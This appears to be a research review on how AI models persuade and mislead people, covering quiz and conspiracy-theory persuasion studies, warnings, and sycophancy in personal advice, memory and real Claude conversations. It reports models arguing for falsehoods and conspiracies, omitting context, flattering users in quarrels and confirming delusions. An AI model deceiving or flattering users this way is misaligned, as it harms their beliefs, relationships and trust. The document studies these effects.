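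Participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for being right, so some may not have thought hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned money by getting people to choose the answers they argued for.

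| Who argued with the quiz taker | Correct answers when arguing for the truth | Correct answers when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82% | 55% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |

Compared with people who worked alone, who got 70% right, Claude helped more than the humans did when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for a wrong one. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer Claude recommended 46% of the time, but people working alone chose wrong answers 30% of the time, so Claude misled people on about 15 of every 100 such questions.

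These quiz takers also seem to have learned from experience. When Claude argued for wrong answers, its success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate with correct answers hardly changed. Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and Claude's success rate was 73% before this happened and 61% afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference.

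This partly conflicts with the finding by Jones and colleagues that people without feedback didn't learn. Payment may have made the quiz takers more alert, and they had ten questions to learn from rather than four. They had also heard that their partner's input might not be helpful, although participants in the other study received a similar caution. The evidence for learning comes from an exploratory analysis, and the people who caught Claude giving false information may already have been harder to persuade.

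### Why people followed the AI more than humans

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People ended up choosing the answer the AI argued for 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The researchers called both "an advisor", and the two behaved very differently, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the label and may not mean that people trust machines more than humans.

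The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend randomly assigned answers, so about half the time they were arguing against their own answer. Even when humans defended the correct answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with about 5% for the AI.

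Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI, which leaves too few mistaken people to make a useful comparison. People who talked to a human adviser were split almost evenly over whether the adviser was a machine, and their belief made no clear difference to whether they were persuaded. People formed these beliefs themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns labels at random, but it fits the earlier experiments in which an AI label gave an argument no advantage.

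A good record helped an AI adviser more than a human one. On the fifth question, people accepted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may expect a program to be more consistent than a person, or a human's weak explanation may have cancelled the benefit of a good record.

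### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who can't judge an answer can still decline to rely on it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do so when an AI is available. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could leave an answer blank or say they didn't know. Some could also consult a language model that the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

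In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. A repeat of the experiment found 44% and 3%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

Their answers were also worse. Where no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, while people without it got 27.5% right. Average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. Some people must have abandoned a correct answer, or never tried to recall it, because the AI offered them a wrong one.

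Other participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for leaving a question unanswered. In the first experiment with these payments, the average rates imply that people lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and 38 cents with it. The payments made people with AI more careful. They consulted it on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 and got 17% right instead of 10%. They also declined to answer slightly more often when later experiments displayed the payment rule beside every question.

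Participants may have had good reason to copy the AI's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong, but participants couldn't have known that. It is reasonable to expect an AI to know more about films than most people do, and several newer models often answered most of these questions correctly. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it shows that people weren't merely copying answers they thought might be wrong. Answering instead of saying "I don't know" would mostly benefit people if the AI were usually right, but nobody has yet tested whether they do so as readily in that case.

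Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer uncritically. In their three experiments, 1,372 people could consult an AI during a reasoning test, and the researchers varied whether its advice was correct (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026). People got about 46% of the answers right without AI, 71% when its advice was correct and 31% when it was faulty (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). The AI increased their confidence even when it was wrong.

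Even so, correct advice raised scores by 25 percentage points and faulty advice lowered them by 15, so people would do better without the AI only if it were wrong more than about 62% of the time. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would leave its users far better informed on average, though they would also believe its errors with confidence.

### Arguments for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also mislead people about subjects that matter more to them than quiz answers. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

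In the first experiment, researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, so truth gave the AI no clear advantage on average. However, the AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. A fact-checking program rated about 27% of the AI's claims in support of the theories as false, so the AI relied mostly on claims that were not clearly false.

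Participants did not seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. Those whose AI argued for a theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative, and no more biased, than did those whose AI argued against one. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37, but that difference is tiny and remained uncertain after a second experiment. People may have liked the AI that argued for a theory because they already half believed it. If so, their approval is weak evidence that the AI was accurate.

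Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, was about as effective as the altered version at both raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories. When GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed. In many of these, it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had without the instruction. A chatbot limited to true statements can still mislead by omission, and checking each sentence would not expose this. For example, it could point out that NASA lost the original recordings of the first moonwalk without mentioning that copies of the television broadcast survive.

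Newer models varied widely in how they responded when the researchers told them to promote conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. People who talked to GPT-5.2 were safer because of how the model behaved, not because they were better at detecting falsehoods.

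After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them and had a second AI rebut its false claims. This correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But it came within minutes and answered exactly what the person had just read, whereas someone misled by an assistant at home gets no such follow-up.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments for a theory made people only slightly more willing, if at all, to post in its favour, even when the arguments had clearly raised their private belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that might be false, partly because it can harm their reputation. This caution would slow the spread of a false belief, but it could also help the belief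 last, because friends can't correct a belief they don't know about.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An assistant may also become less accurate when its developers try only to make it more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Software checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate.

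Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, it persuaded more people, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims of any kind, and they apparently made more errors when they tried to make so many. People therefore responded to the amount of apparent evidence without discounting the false part. If that is right, a company could make its assistant less truthful without intending to deceive anyone.

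### What a warning can do

Even a general warning that doesn't describe a particular chatbot's aims can reduce an AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) asked 3,208 Americans to discuss housing policy or another political topic with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models make honest mistakes, can be instructed to "persuade or manipulate", and may present information selectively.

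The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). This was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the AI had not changed attitudes much to begin with. Also telling people which way the AI would argue did not clearly protect them further. The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, so it seems to have made them wary only of the conversation.

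These results don't show that people got better at telling true claims from false ones. The experiments concerned contested political opinions, and every AI was trying to persuade. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning would also make people reject accurate information. That matters because an assistant's answers are usually correct. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and a warning makes people half as likely to accept each answer, they will reject 19 additional true answers for every additional false one.

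### Estimating how many false beliefs last

A simple formula shows how these findings fit together, and where a person's candour with an assistant could matter:

lasting false beliefs = questions asked × error rate × chance of adoption × chance of no correction

Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 important questions a year. The assistant gets 5% of them wrong, the person believes half of the wrong answers, and 60% of those false beliefs go uncorrected. That leaves 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 lasting false beliefs a year. The numbers here and in the table are invented. The table shows how the total could change if the person became more candid, and each row keeps the changes from the row above.

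| Invented case | Questions | Error rate | Adoption | No correction | Lasting false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5% | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Asks 40 more questions, too embarrassing to ask a person | 140 | 5% | 50% | 60% | 2.1 |
| Keeps those answers private, so fewer errors come to light | 140 | 5% | 50% | 70% | 2.5 |
| Trusts the assistant more after confiding in it | 140 | 5% | 60% | 70% | 2.9 |
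| Gives fuller details, so the answers are more accurate | 140 | 3% | 60% | 70% | 1.8 |

Candour could therefore nearly double the number of false beliefs, but fuller details could undo most of the increase. The formula also measures only the harm. At an error rate of 5%, the 40 extra questions would get 38 correct answers that the person might not otherwise have had.

Researchers have measured parts of this chain, but not the effect of candour on most of it.

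| Factor | What studies have measured | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | People more often choose an AI adviser for an embarrassing imagined problem | That they ask more questions as a result |
| Error rate | 19% of claims were inaccurate when researchers told models to persuade | The error rate in everyday use, and whether fuller details lower it |
| Adoption | Without feedback, 48% of confident people and 89% of unsure people accepted an always-wrong adviser's answer | That confiding in an assistant makes people more likely to adopt its answers |
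| No correction | An immediate correction more than reversed the effect of a misleading conversation | How often people receive corrections, and whether privacy makes them rarer |

The adoption figures come from an adviser that argued for a chosen answer as persuasively as it could. An assistant that occasionally makes a mistake in a routine reply might be less convincing or arouse less suspicion. A user's candour could also raise the error rate if the user describes only one side of a dispute and the assistant agrees with it.

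The formula can also underestimate the harm by treating its factors as independent. Assistants probably make more errors on hard questions, which are also the hardest for people to check. Suppose 80 of the original 100 questions are easy, with an error rate of 1% and an adoption rate of 40%. The other 20 are hard, with an error rate of 21% and an adoption rate of 90%. The averages are still 5% and 50%, but the person adopts about 4.1 errors instead of 2.5. If 60% of them go uncorrected, about 2.5 false beliefs last instead of 1.5.

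Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect on political attitudes remained a month later, so some false beliefs probably fade even if nobody corrects them. But a person may act on a belief before it fades, for instance by stopping a medicine the same evening.

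## What happens when an assistant agrees with whatever it is told?

Sycophancy matters most in conversations where people confide in an assistant. People can check a false claim about a medicine against the leaflet, but a quarrel leaves no such record. When a user asks which side was in the wrong, the assistant usually has only that user's account, and the user often hopes for a particular answer. If the assistant agrees, the user may mistake its agreement for an impartial verdict.

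### One side of a quarrel

Suppose Maya tells an assistant about a fight with her brother, Dan. She had promised to look after their mother for a weekend so he could go away, but cancelled on the Friday afternoon because she was exhausted. Dan shouted at her over the phone, and she hung up. She adds that she has resented him for years and has never told anyone. Then she asks whether she was wrong.

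Everything she has said is true. But she has cancelled twice before, and didn't mention it because she felt she had a good reason each time. She also doesn't know that Dan planned the trip to try to save his marriage. However candid she is, she can't tell the assistant what she has overlooked or never knew.

A flattering assistant might tell Maya that she set a healthy boundary, that Dan's outburst shows how little he values her, and that she owes him nothing. It might even treat her confession that she has felt resentful for years as proof that she had cause.

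In an honest reply, the assistant might say that caring for a parent is tiring and that being shouted at hurts, but that Dan had no time to find anyone else. It might ask whether this had happened before and what the weekend meant to him. It could suggest that she apologise for the late notice without accepting the shouting. The assistant can write this without knowing about the earlier cancellations, as long as it doesn't judge Dan on evidence it doesn't have.

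Real assistants give flattering replies. In a case described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

### Why assistants take the user's side

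Assistants tend to agree with users partly because of how developers train them. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree, even if nobody intended this.

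According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*, developers now also use training examples based on written principles, but human feedback remains central, and most of it captures short-term preferences. Maya can rate a reply within seconds, but she may not know for weeks whether it helped her make up with Dan.

People seem to favour agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that supported their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the supportive one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another version to say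 that their choice gave the most useful advice.

Users can also push an assistant towards agreement during a conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships.

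One form of pushback was to supply a lot of one-sided detail, so opening up can put pressure on an assistant to agree. These are only correlations, and the disputes in which people push back may also be harder to judge. Anthropic thinks Claude is less likely to stay neutral under pressure because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic.

### How often models excuse the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Science* published the paper in March 2026, after an October 2025 preprint with one fewer experiment. The researchers measured how often the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

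On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post had condemned the writer, but the models excused the writer in 51% of them on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average of these three results in percentage points.

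The Reddit result is hard to interpret. The researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned, so the models could err only by being too lenient, and random guessing would have excused about half the writers. The models also had to give only a verdict, without the questions or qualifications that a normal reply might include.

Giving a model each side of a conflict separately is a better test of flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* with 1,591 conflicts and GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. With no special instructions, in 24.6% of the conflicts the model told both parties that they were not at fault. With instructions to value accuracy over agreement, it still did so in 19.4%.

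Those instructions made more difference when a simulated user repeatedly disputed the model's answers to factual questions. By the end, 82% of its answers were correct with the instructions and 60% without them. Its scores on ordinary knowledge questions were about the same either way, so the instructions mainly affected how readily it gave in.

Anthropic found a lower rate of sycophancy in everyday use, 9% of the guidance conversations from March and April 2026. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Unlike the people in the Reddit posts, many of these users were presumably in the right, so the 9% and the 51% are not comparable. Anthropic was also assessing its own product and used another Claude model to grade the conversations.

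Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included the kinds of pushback it had seen. It tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so the new training may not account for all of the drop, but developers can evidently reduce sycophancy.

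### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. All four writers were in the wrong according to readers but not according to GPT-4o. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour, in either a warm or a machine-like style. The second experiment, with 801 people, instead varied whether the reply supposedly came from an AI or a person.

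In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right, flattering minus critical AI | Willingness to repair, flattering minus critical AI |
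|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, label varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. They were about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair, based on a rough calculation from the paper's confidence intervals. People who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical reply.

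People liked the flattering AI more. After the live conversations, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it 8% to 9% more. They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group. The critical AI treated people's behaviour as unjustified, so some of the gap may come from its criticism rather than from the other AI's flattery. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often read them as approval.

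Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared flattering and neutral AI in an experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that flattery alone has a smaller effect than the table implies, although blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right. It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for.

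Labelling the adviser as human or AI made no significant difference to how much its flattery affected people's judgement, even though they trusted it more when it was labelled human. Flattery seems to work even without a machine's reputation for neutrality. But it had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. In the preprint, participants described the flattering AI with words like "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the critical one. Maya could likewise leave her conversation believing she had got an outside opinion, when the assistant had mostly repeated her own.

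### Warning people about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same kind of flattering AI. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

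Saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people see the chatbot as less moral (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and less objective (by 0.11), and made them less inclined to use it again. But neither warning clearly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The evidence that the warnings affected perception and influence differently is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's feeling of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the reduction in perceived objectivity, but only the reduction in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.20 in feeling right, about a third of the difference between flattering and critical AI in the earlier live experiment. The evidence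 on repairing relationships is weaker still, because the simpler warning could have undone more than half of that difference without the study reliably detecting it.

Even so, these warnings seem to have worked less well than the one that roughly halved AI's influence on political attitudes. A warning may do more to help people discount an argument about housing policy than praise for how they treated their brother. The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. People may also doubt that flattery sways them, even if they accept that it sways others.

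### Three weeks of flattery

Friends and relatives could counteract a flattering assistant, as long as people still talk to them and value what they say. To study this, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

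People who used the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the flattering AI seems to have affected how its users felt about that time.

The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to comparison. A distracted friend may be more disappointing after a morning with an assistant that always seems understanding. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. These figures fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't vary feeling understood separately from flattery. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, and part of the difference could have come from the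 neutral AI raising satisfaction.

By the end of the study, people who used the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. People who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters for 28 days showed a similar shift towards AI.

### Everyday tasks

Flattery may have less effect on subjects that have little to do with a person's self-image. Naveed and Fain also ran an experiment in which 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with GPT-5.4-mini. For three groups, the model was instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. A fourth group used it with no special instructions.

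People changed their ratings of the policies in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions of the assistant. But counting changes is a poor way to measure flattery's effect, because an assistant that agrees with people may strengthen the opinions they already have. Opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% with the others. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the uninstructed one, though the evidence for an overall difference was borderline. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

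In a second experiment, 198 people used one of the same versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. The emails improved by similar amounts whichever version people used. An assistant probably has less opportunity to mislead someone about a complaint over the wrong headphones than about a family quarrel.

In the policy discussions, people were least satisfied with the objective version, rating it 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the uninstructed version. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one, perhaps because that one was already agreeable. A company that judged its assistant only by users' ratings would therefore have little reason to make it more objective, though in this study more flattery would not have helped either.

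### Assistants that remember the user

Memory could make an assistant less one-sided. If Maya had mentioned her earlier cancellations in past conversations, the assistant could bring them up. But several studies have found that storing information about a user makes models more agreeable. *PersistBench (2026)* notes that Claude and Gemini, like ChatGPT, appear to add saved memories to the start of each new conversation, so old information can influence advice on a new problem.

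Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students. They asked five models about ten conflicts in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer. Each model answered once with no information about the user and again with a short profile drawn from a student's chats. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

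| Model | Sycophantic replies without personal information | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |

Developers have released newer models since, so these figures show how much models can differ rather than how the latest ones behave. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused some of the increase in sycophancy. When Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini received the students' full conversations instead, sycophancy rose by only 2 to 12 points. For Llama 4 Scout, it rose by 25 points, more than with the profiles.

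In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found that models can be more likely to repeat a user's mistake when they rely on short notes than when they have the full conversation. They generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief, then tested whether models repeated the mistake later. With the full conversation available, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions. With Mem0, a commercial add-on that saves short notes, it did so on 41.2%. On science and medical questions the figures were much lower, at 1.1% and 3.5%.

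The notes tended to keep the user's claims and leave out the assistant's corrections. In further tests, the rate with Mem0 was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (44%) or argued against it (42%). It fell to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake, because the notes then recorded the change of mind. If Maya had once said that Dan never helps, and the assistant had questioned this, a later conversation might start from a note that Dan never helps.

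These were artificial conversations, and the memory systems were add-ons rather than the ones built into ChatGPT or Claude. But the same effect could plausibly occur wherever software summarises what a user says. Memory can also help, as accurate notes often led the models from a wrong answer to the right one. Sycophancy fell substantially when the notes were changed to include the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange.

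### Distorted views of reality in real conversations

A flattering assistant could do more harm if it confirms the same suspicion each time a user returns with it. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had another Claude model rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion or presenting a made-up claim as fact.

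The potential for distortion was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In about 1 in 2,100 (0.048%), users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. In some of the worst conversations, Claude responded to stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built increasingly elaborate theories on its answers.

The risk was more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs or to let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for the user. When beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was flattering agreement rather than invented facts, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A reply telling Maya that Dan doesn't value her would fit this pattern.

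The true rates could be higher, because people rarely return to a chat to report that it misled them. They could also be lower, because the model rating the conversations, like the assistant, had only the user's account, so it could not verify whether a partner whom Claude called abusive really was. Although severe cases are rare, the researchers calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

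In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer that trained an assistant on those ratings alone could therefore reinforce potentially harmful behaviour.

### Support and insincere agreement

There is a reasonable case for some validation, because people who are ashamed or frightened may need to feel understood before they can think about what to do. If an assistant starts with criticism, they may stop listening. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal problem with flattering AI felt more emotionally supported than those who talked to neutral AI (by 0.54 standard deviations) and felt that it recognised their strengths more (by 0.73). They found its practical advice no more or less useful.

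However, the three-week study found no sign that this support carried over into the rest of people's lives. Compared with neutral AI, flattering AI did not make people feel more understood by others or more open to being wrong.

An assistant can be supportive without endorsing what the user did. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, but a warm tone made no significant difference to either. Training an assistant to offer this kind of support may be difficult, though. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

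One way to tell support from insincere agreement is to imagine the other person telling the story. Agreement is insincere if it depends on who is asking rather than on what happened. An assistant could tell both Maya and Dan that the weekend sounded painful, because it probably was for both of them, but it could not honestly tell each of them that the other was entirely to blame.

An honest assistant should still agree when the evidence supports the user. If Maya had said that Dan hit her, a balanced discussion of his feelings could be dangerous. The assistant would have only her account, but it could still say that violence is unacceptable and help her get to safety without claiming to know everything about the relationship.

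Anthropic gives a less serious example of a reply that is both frank and kind. Someone asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It could answer honestly on both points because it had the messages to read and the person had confided their anxiety.
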